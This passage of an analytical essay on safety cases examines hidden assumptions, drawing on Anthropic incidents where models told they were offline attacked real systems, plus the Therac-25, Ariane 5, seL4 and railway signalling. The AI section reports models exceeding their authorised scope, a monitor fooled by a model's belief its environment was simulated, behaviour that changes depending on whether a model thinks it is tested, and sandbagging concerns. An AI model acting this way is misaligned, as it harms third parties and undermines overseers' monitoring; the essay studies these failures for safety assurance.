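Anthropic later ran several of its safeguards over the transcripts of the first three incidents to see which would have caught them. It names each incident after the model involved.

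| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against cyberattacks | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards | Would probably have missed it | Would have flagged it | Would have flagged it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

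The classifiers' perfect record is of little use for the exercises themselves. The classifiers would have triggered almost as soon as they processed the instructions, probably because the instructions describe an attack, so no exercise could have gone ahead. A control argument for this kind of testing needs safeguards that distinguish a permitted attack on a practice machine from an attack on a third party's machine.

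The offline monitor's failure matters more for how a safety case counts its safeguards. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this, flagging about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half. Because the model's judgement and the monitor both depended on the same false description of the environment, they were not the two separate safeguards that a safety case might have counted.

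### Behaviour under a false description

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. It had told the models that they were offline and set them to attack something, and they had treated what they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic later decided that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because it had based them only on what the models wrote. It now attributes the incidents partly to faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and were too willing to risk harm to finish a task.

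Much of the evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the history of the run, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified only 1% as such. Anthropic also restarted the run from chosen points with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model write more often that they might be real, but hardly changed what it did. When the evidence included an explicit statement that a machine was live on the public internet, the model dropped its original plan every time, though in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

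The other two models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. The internal research model tested whether its environment was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped when it later realised its mistake. Anthropic at first took this as an encouraging sign about newer models, but the same model carried on in most reruns, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time.

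The false prompt therefore explains only part of what happened. The experiments still weaken any trustworthiness argument that relies on a model's good behaviour in tests, because that behaviour may depend on what people have told the model about its surroundings and what it infers from them.

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it tried to measure the problem. It built simulated exercises modelled on the Mythos 5 incident and had an automated auditor try to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The results are good evidence that the newer models behave better in simulations of this kind, but weaker evidence about what they would do on a real network.

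Training may have contributed too. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so the company suspects that its models tend to conclude they are in one when unsure. That conclusion is usually correct in training, but it was false on the misconfigured machines, and the people who could have corrected it were partly mistaken in the same way.

### What Anthropic changed

By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed its own and its partners' cybersecurity evaluations under new rules. A new classifier monitors Anthropic's internal evaluations as they run. If a model tries to escape the environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to environments with stronger isolation. It searched recent internal evaluations for similar errors and found various misconfigurations that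 models had used, but none had led to harm outside the sandbox.

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. By default, the test environment should have no outside connection except to the model, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, since a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another. They should monitor each run as it happens, with a monitor that can distinguish systems in scope from those outside it.

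In a safety case, these practices would be application conditions, because the partner must now meet them for the argument that testing is safe to hold. The safety case should include a record that the partner verified the network before a given evaluation, since a promise to do so is weaker evidence.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access". An instruction doesn't become false when someone misconfigures a network, but instructions are still much weaker than isolation. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

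Verifying that a machine is offline doesn't help when a test needs internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. For such tests, Anthropic now works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its scope. Before releasing a model, Anthropic now also tests it on an exercise with a misconfigured environment and no permitted solution.

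### Contractors outside the biological-weapons filters

The second false assumption concerned contractors who help train Claude. Anthropic pays them to converse with models and rate the answers on what it calls human feedback platforms, then uses the ratings in training. In May 2025, Anthropic first released a model with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the human feedback platforms until April 2026.

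Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Anthropic had labelled the traffic as internal, which switched off the filters and the logging of suspicious exchanges.

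Anthropic wrongly assumed that it could trust anyone whose traffic carried an internal label without applying the classifiers, which had not themselves failed. Outside vendors had screened the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors' screening was too weak for this purpose. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed a separate incident that also counts against the assumption, in which a few contractors went beyond the tasks they had been given and used Claude models for other things. They used Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models, which ran for about two weeks without the biological filters.

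Anthropic still had the raw conversations, so it could look for harm afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people had sent in the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from contractors deliberately testing the model's defences, and 62 came from neither group. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the contractors' transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

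Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. That seems reasonable, if Sonnet 5 did not overlook much. But the safeguard meant to protect against dangerous contractors was missing for eleven months, so the outcome depended on how the contractors behaved. Anthropic also concluded that the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar gaps it did not know about.

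### The February and August Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble safety cases for the whole company. In each one, Anthropic sets out how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, describes the safeguards and rates the remaining risk. It presented the first, *Risk Report* (February 2026), as an assessment of its activities "as a whole", including models it runs only internally. On that wording, the contractors' conversations were in scope.

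Anthropic acknowledged in August that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report lists real-time classifiers among its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, along with manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers. In practice, about 50,000 contractors were exempt, and Anthropic had not vetted them. A broad statement of scope made this harder to notice because it gave readers no list of channels to compare with the safeguards.

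In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, The Next Web reported, it corrected this to "low" for the period the February report covered. Anthropic was right to raise the rating for a missing safeguard even though it had found no clear misuse, because the rating had relied on evidence about the filters, and that evidence did not apply to one large group of users.

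Most news coverage focused on a different change in the August report. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty.

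The blogger thezvi, in a commentary also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, was unconvinced by Anthropic's case, which relies partly on monitoring that would reveal a seriously misaligned model, because the company had not noticed the open internet connection until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. This is a fair objection to how widely the monitoring applied. Anthropic described monitoring that mainly covered its employees' use of the models, and it had checked most evaluation transcripts only by sampling. Even strong evidence that monitoring works for employee use would have given little reason to think it works for evaluations.

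### METR's assurance checklist

An outside reviewer cannot inspect everything a developer assumes. METR tried a partial remedy in 2025 when it reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier argument that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR listed the assumptions on which it expected its judgement to depend and asked Anthropic to confirm or reject each one, with a brief explanation. It calls this list an assurance checklist.

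METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the ten items but keeps Anthropic's answers confidential. One item is that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another is that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. In the longest item, Anthropic is asked to confirm that it knows of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly clear or innocent. Other items cover whether METR had received enough access and information to judge the model's abilities.

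To check the answers, METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew of an error could object. It then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the answers, but had completed only one by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

Anthropic initially said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for the details behind this claim, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The original answer was apparently an honest mistake.

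The checklist as written could not have caught either of the errors that came to light in 2026. Its items concern the model and METR's ability to evaluate it, not whether test machines are offline or which users the filters cover. This is not a criticism of METR, whose review was about sabotage and took place before the first known internet incident. The contractor gap already existed, but it belonged to a different category of risk.

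Adding the missing items would not have been enough if METR had accepted a simple "yes", because Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the machines were offline and would have confirmed it in good faith. An interview with an employee would probably have produced the same answer. The table shows what a reviewer could have requested instead.

| Assumption | Likely answer if METR had only asked | Evidence that would have tested it |
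|---|---|---|
| The test machines cannot reach the internet | Yes, from both companies | The result of an attempt to connect from each machine before each evaluation |
| The biological-weapons filters cover all users except those with an approved exemption | Yes | A comparison, for each channel, of all exchanges with those that the filters processed |
| Anthropic has vetted every exempt user | Yes, if the person answering thought only of customers who had applied for an exemption | A list of all accounts that bypass the filters, matched against vetting records |

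None of this evidence requires new research. The comparison of exchanges would have exposed the contractor gap especially clearly, because the filters had processed nothing from those platforms. But someone would still have had to list the platforms as a channel, which Anthropic did not do in February.

External review of the Risk Reports has so far been narrow. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined one section of the February report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, but did not cover the section on biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the report came out. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

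Anthropic has been unusually frank in reporting on itself. It searched for the internet incidents before any victim complained, published its mistakes, withdrew its own more favourable explanation and corrected a risk rating that few outsiders could have challenged. It has also agreed to let METR independently investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, whom Anthropic will allow to share confidential information. This gives METR a much better chance of testing Anthropic's assumptions than it had in 2025, when it worked from a questionnaire and one interview.

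## Therac-25 and Ariane 5: software moved away from what kept it safe

Anthropic's two false assumptions were about environments it had not checked. An assumption can also be true of one machine and become false when engineers reuse the software on another. The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996. Both ran software from older machines, where the faults behind these accidents had caused no known harm.

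### The Therac-20's interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company, CGR, built the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an older machine that already worked without one. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the computer as a convenience. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks blocked unsafe operations elsewhere in the machine.

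AECL designed the Therac-25, which went on sale in late 1982, around computer control, and used software in place of some of the hardware protection. The company's engineers started from the software of an earlier machine, the Therac-6, and reused routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the reused routines until after the accidents.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment required an electron beam with about 100 times the current, and a rotating turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path for each kind of treatment. A mismatch between the beam and the turntable endangered the patient, and the machine relied largely on software to prevent one.

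At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator twice selected X-rays out of habit and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The software could miss a correction made within about eight seconds, leaving beam settings that did not match the turntable. On the first occasion, 21 March 1986, the display wrongly showed that the patient had received far too little radiation, so the operator turned the beam on again. A second patient received an overdose on 11 April, and both patients died of their injuries.

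Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, heard about Tyler and wondered whether the centre's Therac-20 had the same fault. Fuses and breakers had been shutting that machine down since the centre acquired it, sometimes three times a week when new students were learning to use it, and then not for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of correcting entries were triggering the same fault as in Tyler. The Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance on that machine.

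The shared fault explains only the two Tyler overdoses. A different software fault led to the last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, and the causes of the first three remain uncertain. Leveson and Turner argue that coding errors alone don't explain the accidents. They also cite poor software engineering, unrealistic risk estimates, the missing interlocks and AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries.

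AECL carried out a new safety analysis for the Therac-25 in March 1983. The analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing, on a simulator and in the field, had reduced them. It assigned a tiny probability to the computer selecting the wrong treatment mode, but apparently counted only hardware faults as possible causes. Doing a new analysis was therefore not enough unless it also covered the job that the missing hardware had done.

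The repairs that US regulators approved in 1987 included an independent check on the turntable and a circuit that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software does. A clinic in Vancouver had already added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that the agency could not be certain all the dangerous software faults were gone, but was confident that the added hardware and software protection would prevent another catastrophe.

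### Ariane 5's first flight

A rocket's inertial reference system measures its orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one as a back-up, with nearly the same design and software as on Ariane 4. Part of the software aligned the units before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this function kept running until about 40 seconds into the flight, so that controllers could resume the countdown after a late hold without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the function after lift-off because its countdown was different, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

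The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) sets out how the reused function destroyed the rocket:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The alignment function was still running and calculated an unusually high value for a variable called horizontal bias, which depends on that velocity.
2. The software tried to store this value as a 16-bit signed integer, a format that holds nothing above 32,767. The value was too large, which caused an error.
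3. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The back-up unit shut down first, and the active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces began to tear it apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

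The back-up was useless against this error because it ran the same software. The designers had included it to handle random hardware failures, in which one unit breaks and the other still works.

Engineers had considered this kind of error years earlier. They found seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's load within 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

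Several project partners had agreed to this decision, but the board found no reference to the reasons in the source code. There was so much project documentation that the assumption was in effect hidden from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. An engineer reading the code could see that only some variables were protected, but could not tell that the choice depended on how the rocket flew.

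The reasoning was incomplete even for Ariane 4. The software was safe on that rocket because horizontal bias could not come near the limit early in the flight. But the board concluded that nobody had fully analysed what values horizontal bias could take after lift-off. Ariane 4's successful flights may have made the missing analysis harder to notice.

### A lost layer and an exceeded range

A safety case for each older machine could have made a sound claim about the software that its engineers later reused.

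| | Therac-20 | Ariane 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supportable claim | A software error in setting up the electron beam cannot harm the patient | Horizontal bias cannot make the reference system shut down |
| Assumption | Independent circuits keep the beam off | The rocket's early flight keeps the variable well below the software's limit |
| Invalidating condition | Someone uses the software on a machine without those circuits | Someone uses the software on a rocket whose flight could exceed the limit |

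The two claims failed for different reasons, which a simple formula makes clear:

P(harm) = P(dangerous output) × P(nothing stops it, given that output).

Moving from the Therac-20 to the Therac-25 raised the second factor. Operators of the Therac-20 were already triggering the fault, but the Therac-25 lacked the circuits that had made it harmless. Moving from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5 raised the first factor, because the conversion error had been practically impossible on the old flight path and was almost certain on the new one.

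Coding agents can run into either problem. An agent that moves from a disposable virtual machine to a bare laptop loses a protective layer, so its ordinary mistakes start to matter, and someone has to reconsider every fault that the layer made tolerable. If a company instead keeps the agent in the same virtual machine but gives it much larger projects, the agent may exceed the range in which anyone tested it, so someone has to compare the new inputs with that range.

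It is unknown whether AECL ever wrote down the condition that kept the Therac-20 safe. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, and information about the software's development is partial. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later engineers do not undo them by accident. Since AECL's quality manager apparently did not know that the software had been reused, such a record would have had to accompany the code.

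The Ariane board wanted a "declaration of limitation" to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. Railway engineers routinely pass on this kind of information with their equipment, as application conditions. To be useful, the declaration would have needed to include the highest safe value of horizontal bias, because the next engineer would not know what to calculate from "suitable for Ariane 4" alone.

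Engineers also need a figure from the new platform to compare with a stated limit. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the reference system's specification, so the system's supplier didn't have that figure. The project had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it replaced them with software models, partly because it considered the units fully qualified. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and treating the documents that justify the code as carefully as the code itself.

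### What a service record supports

The Ariane engineers had a good reason to leave the software alone, since it had worked on Ariane 4 and any change could have introduced a new fault. Real operation also exposes software to situations that no tester thought of, so a safety case should not ignore years of successful use.

Aviation rules do allow evidence from a program's service history. According to the *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), whether that evidence is acceptable depends on six things: control of the software's versions, effective reporting of problems, the software's stability and maturity, the relevance of the old environment, the actual error rates, and the effect of any modifications. The handbook adds that applicants have made little use of this route, partly because relevance is hard to demonstrate.

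If a component in a given environment fails dangerously at a constant average rate λ, its chance of running T hours without such a failure is e^(−λT). If the limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, a component that only just met it would have about a 5% chance of running 300,000 hours without one, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. A clean record of that length is therefore good evidence that the true rate in that environment is below the limit.

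But λ describes a component in a particular environment. The software has the same faults wherever it runs, but the environment determines how often inputs trigger them. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, therefore require similar environments as well as complete records of failures and operating time. They calculate that even if the reference system had worked without failure on all 116 Ariane 4 flights, at about an hour each, the record would be far too short for any recognised level of safety. That total overstates the relevant experience, because many of the flights came after 1996 and the alignment function ran for only about 40 seconds of each. Even a longer record would not have helped, because no Ariane 4 flight could have tested Ariane 5's higher velocity.

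A component's operating record can mislead even when the new environment stays within its specification. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, imagines a temperature sensor with more than half a million hours of failure-free operation. Extreme heat was rare in the old plants, and operators shut the plant down and restarted it afterwards. The new plant is extremely hot for a few hours every day. The sensor's new supporting chips report errors more often in those conditions, and its software cannot handle so many at once, so it fails about every two weeks even though its specification covers that heat. Declaring the permitted temperature range would not have revealed the problem, because the extremes were within that range but occurred more often.

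A safety record also depends on what engineers count as a failure. If a hospital recorded only injuries, the Therac-20 would have had an excellent record on the fault it shared with the Therac-25, but that record would have been evidence about the software and the interlocks together. The blown fuses were evidence against the software itself. If AECL had collected reports of them and traced the cause, the Therac-20's history would have been a strong argument against removing the interlocks.

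Evidence from an old platform can still support a safety claim about a new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much an automated car's safe driving in winter can raise confidence in its safety in summer. The calculation starts from 80% confidence that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000 in either season, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. The target is at most one failure in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, an assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car meets the target. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%.

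In this example, 1,000 old scenarios are worth about 120 new ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The ratio depends on the starting beliefs, so it is not a general rule. Counting the old scenarios as evidence also depends on a justified belief that the new environment is no worse than the old one. Anyone who had compared the Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 trajectories would have seen that this belief was unjustified. It would also be unjustified for a company moving a coding agent from a virtual machine to a bare laptop, but it might be justified for a company moving its agent the other way.

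Suppose a company has run a coding agent in disposable virtual machines for a year without losing a single customer file. This is good evidence that the agent is safe in those machines on that kind of work, but hardly any evidence that it would be safe on a laptop, because it may have often deleted the wrong files in machines that the company was about to destroy. A log of those deletions, like a list of blown fuses, would be much more useful for deciding whether to move the agent to a laptop. Even an empty log would leave some doubt, since Anthropic's experiments after its internet incidents suggest that a model's behaviour can depend on what it infers about its surroundings.

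## The seL4 kernel: proofs that cover some processors and not others

The Ariane project's documents in effect hid the assumption that destroyed the rocket. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel used in autonomous aircraft and electric cars, publish what their proofs assume, along with a list of platforms and what they have proved about the kernel on each one.

A kernel runs with the processor's full privileges and keeps programs out of each other's memory, so a bug in it can break the isolation of every process sandbox and container on the machine. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code, and mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves file systems, network software and device drivers to ordinary programs, so it has only about 10,000 lines. A program on seL4 can use a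 piece of memory or contact another program only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that grants that right.

### What the proofs establish

The seL4 project has four main kinds of proof, and a computer checks each one:

- **Functional correctness:** the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes and nothing more.
- **Binary correctness:** the compiled machine code behaves as the functional-correctness proof takes the C code to behave.
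- **Integrity:** the kernel prevents a program from changing data without authorisation.
- **Confidentiality:** the kernel prevents a program from learning other programs' information without authorisation.

The first two connect the specification to the machine code. If B(x) is the set of everything x can do, they establish that

B(machine code) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(specification).

The integrity theorem shows that nothing in B(specification) lets a program alter data without permission, so nothing in B(machine code) does either. If a platform lacks one of these proofs, the conclusion needs other support on that platform.

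The developers finished the first functional-correctness proof in 2009. It took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Because the proofs take so much work, they have always covered fewer platforms than the kernel runs on. The gap may narrow, since Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

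### Coverage by configuration

Andronick warned seL4's users in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading the kernel does not give them a verified one. Each proof applies to the source code produced by one set of build options. seL4's *Verified Configurations* names a file for each set. The table combines that page with later announcements from Proofcraft (2026), the company that does much of the verification. A dash means the project lists no completed proof.

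| Configuration file | Processor and main options | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM_verified | 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARM_imx8mm_verified | 32-bit Arm, floating point | Yes | – | – |
| ARM_HYP_verified, ARM_HYP_exynos5_verified | 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | – | – |
| ARM_MCS_verified | 32-bit Arm, real-time extensions | Design only | – | – |
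| AARCH64_verified | 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode, floating point | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | – |
| RISCV64_verified | 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RISCV64_MCS_verified | 64-bit RISC-V, real-time extensions | Yes, since June 2026 | – | – |
| X64_verified | 64-bit x86, floating point | Yes | – | – |

The guarantees depend on more than the processor. Only one of the four rows for 32-bit Arm has the full set of proofs. The file names can also be misleading, since the proof for ARM_MCS_verified does not yet extend to its C code.

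A company that runs two programs on seL4 may want to claim that one cannot alter the other's data. With ARM_verified, it can cite a theorem that extends to the machine code, provided its assumptions hold. The proof for X64_verified shows only that the C code matches the specification, so the company has to trust the compiler and find another reason to believe that the specification prevents one program from altering the other's data.

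The security theorems for other processors give some reason to expect that the same properties hold on x64, but the 64-bit Arm version gives reason for caution. Engineers working on its integrity proof found that the kernel could sometimes undo a legitimate change to a virtual machine's timer settings, even though that version already had a functional-correctness proof. The release notes for seL4 14.0.0 (2025) record the fix.

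The 64-bit Arm row matters most for coding agents, because AARCH64_verified is the only configuration in the table that has both hypervisor mode and the security proofs. Agents generally need a full operating system such as Linux. seL4 can run Linux inside a virtual machine, but doing so requires hypervisor mode. On x64, turning on virtualisation takes the kernel outside its verified configuration.

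None of these proofs covers a kernel running on several processor cores at once, because they model the kernel as doing one thing at a time (Mcleod, *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels*). The developers are now working on proofs for a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, which seL4's *Development Roadmap* schedules for completion in the third quarter of 2028. Proofs for the real-time extensions, which let the kernel guarantee processor time to critical tasks, should come sooner. Proofcraft is now extending the functional-correctness proof for these extensions from RISC-V to 64-bit Arm.

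### Discharging the assumptions

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs leave to other evidence. Whoever builds a system on the kernel has to supply that evidence for the actual machine.

seL4's proofs assume that the processor works as its formal model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. An engineer should check the manufacturer's list of known faults, keep the machine within its operating limits and control physical access. The proofs also assume a few hundred lines of assembly code are correct, including those that manage the processor's caches. The developers review this code by hand and test it, and an engineer can repeat the tests on the chosen board.

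The proofs apply only once the kernel is in memory in a consistent initial state, so they don't cover the roughly 1,200 lines of boot code that start it. An engineer has to review this code for the target board and test that the kernel starts with the right memory and devices. At the 2026 seL4 Summit, Daniel Schwyn of the hosting company Neutrality proposed moving decisions about memory and devices out of the boot code, which would make it easier to specify the initial state the kernel requires.

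**Direct memory access.** Many network cards and disk controllers write to memory directly, bypassing the protection that the kernel controls. An engineer can leave such devices out, which is rarely practical, or formally verify their drivers. Some processors have a unit that restricts which memory devices can access, but no verified configuration covers it, so an argument that relies on it needs separate evidence. Verifying a driver is feasible, as Michal Podhradsky of the software company Galois showed at the summit when he described how a team had verified an existing network driver, using a model of the device reconstructed from its datasheet. But datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, as Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney also noted there, so the model needs to be checked against the device.

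**System configuration.** The integrity theorem requires that programs meant to be isolated have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of programs that the kernel runs in separate time slots. An engineer therefore has to write down the intended permissions and show that the running system matches them. For ARM_verified, the project has a verified program that sets up the permissions from a formal description. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated check of an earlier step, the translation from a developer's system description into the formal one.

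A program that cannot read another program's memory may still get information about it from how long its own operations take, because the two share the processor's caches. The confidentiality proof does not cover such leaks. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a remedy called time protection, which researchers are still verifying. Until they finish, an engineer can put secrets and untrusted programs on separate machines, or argue that a timing leak would do little harm. The integrity proof does not assume that timing leaks are absent, so an engineer who claims only that an agent cannot damage files can ignore them.

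### The defect record

The project reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, and no integrity defects since the integrity proofs were complete. By Heiser's rule of thumb, 10,000 lines of ordinary code would contain 10 to 30 bugs. Over the same period, people have found defects in unverified configurations, including mature ones.

- In 2024, the developers fixed a crash in an Arm configuration that combined hypervisor mode with several cores. The release notes for seL4 13.0.0 describe that configuration as not thoroughly tested but "generally assumed to be working".
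- In 2025, they fixed a critical defect in the unverified virtualisation code for x86, which had been there since version 4.0.0.
- In July 2026, they fixed another critical defect in x86 virtualisation, which could have broken the isolation of a virtual machine completely.

The July 2026 release also repaired two faults that affected verified configurations. The more serious one could crash the whole system and was present in every earlier version of the 32-bit Arm kernel without hypervisor mode. That includes ARM_verified, the configuration with the most complete proofs. According to the release notes for seL4 16.0.0 (2026), this fault concerned cache maintenance, which the proofs assume to be correct. The other fault concerned switching between programs, which the proofs also assume to be correct.

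"No defects in verified code" is a much narrower claim than "no defects in verified configurations", because verified configurations also contain unverified code. A crash affects an operator the same way whether the fault was in verified or unverified code. The project openly says it has found small defects in every class of unverified code inside verified configurations.

The comparison is still good evidence that the proofs work. The same project maintains verified and unverified code to similar standards, and defects keep appearing only in the unverified code. If the specification had been badly wrong, or the proof checker unsound, years of use would probably have exposed it. But the comparison does not measure how many defects the proofs prevented, because the unverified configurations include multicore operation and x86 virtualisation, which are hard to program correctly, and the project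 does not publish hours of use for each configuration.

The number of recorded defects also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. Version 17.0.0, released in autumn 2026, followed an audit of unverified configurations and of code that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 developers thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. A rise in reported defects after such an audit doesn't mean the kernel has become worse.

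### Recording guarantees by platform

Even without proofs, other projects can record their guarantees as seL4 does, with a named configuration file, a list of properties for each configuration and a public list of assumptions. seL4's release notes also list which configurations and versions each security defect affects, so an operator can tell whether a given machine needs attention.

A company could keep a similar table for a coding agent. The entries below are invented.

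| Settings file | Cannot write outside the project folder | Cannot read private files | Cannot contact unapproved addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloud-vm | Tested 2 November | Tested 2 November | Tested 2 November |
| laptop-sandbox | Tested 4 November, shell commands only | No claim | Tested 4 November |
| laptop-bare | No claim | No claim | No claim |

"No claim" is more useful than an empty cell, which might mean someone forgot to fill it in. The dates matter because a test covers only the versions tested, and because tables go out of date. In May 2026, seL4's own page still listed the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm as in progress, about a year after Proofcraft had completed it. That error was harmless because it understated the guarantee. An agent's table is more likely to overstate the guarantee, because an update can weaken a sandbox without anyone editing the table.

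The table is useful only if people can tell which row applies to them. The seL4 FAQ describes a simple check. Each build produces a file containing the exact C code that the prover reads for that configuration. If an engineer changes a line of source code and this file stays the same, the proof does not cover that line. Each installation of a coding agent could similarly report the settings in force, so that the company could compare them with the file it tested. The comparison would be evidence for the goal "this installation matches C1".

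### Permissions above the kernel

The same list of questions includes "If I run seL4, is my system secure?", with the answer "Not automatically, no." The proofs show that the kernel enforces whatever permissions the system's designer has chosen, but not that those permissions are sensible.

A coding agent in a virtual machine on AARCH64_verified could therefore empty a customer database it has permission to change, even though every theorem holds. The safety case needs a separate argument for each permission the agent holds, covering the worst the agent could do with it.

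## Railway signalling: conditions handed from a product to each installation

seL4's developers publish what their proofs assume, but an engineer who builds on the kernel does not have to show anyone that those assumptions hold. European railway signalling does require this. A signalling product's safety case passes application conditions to whoever installs the product, and the installation's own safety case has to account for each one.

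The rules are in EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems. The Dutch standards body published the 2018 edition (NEN, 2018), and a successor appeared in May 2026.

### The three levels of safety case

EN 50129 distinguishes three kinds of safety case by how much their authors know about where the system will run. The examples in the table concern an interlocking, the system that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes.

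| Level | Example | What the case can claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic product | A controller that operates signals | The product meets a safety target wherever its conditions hold | Which kinds of system will use it |
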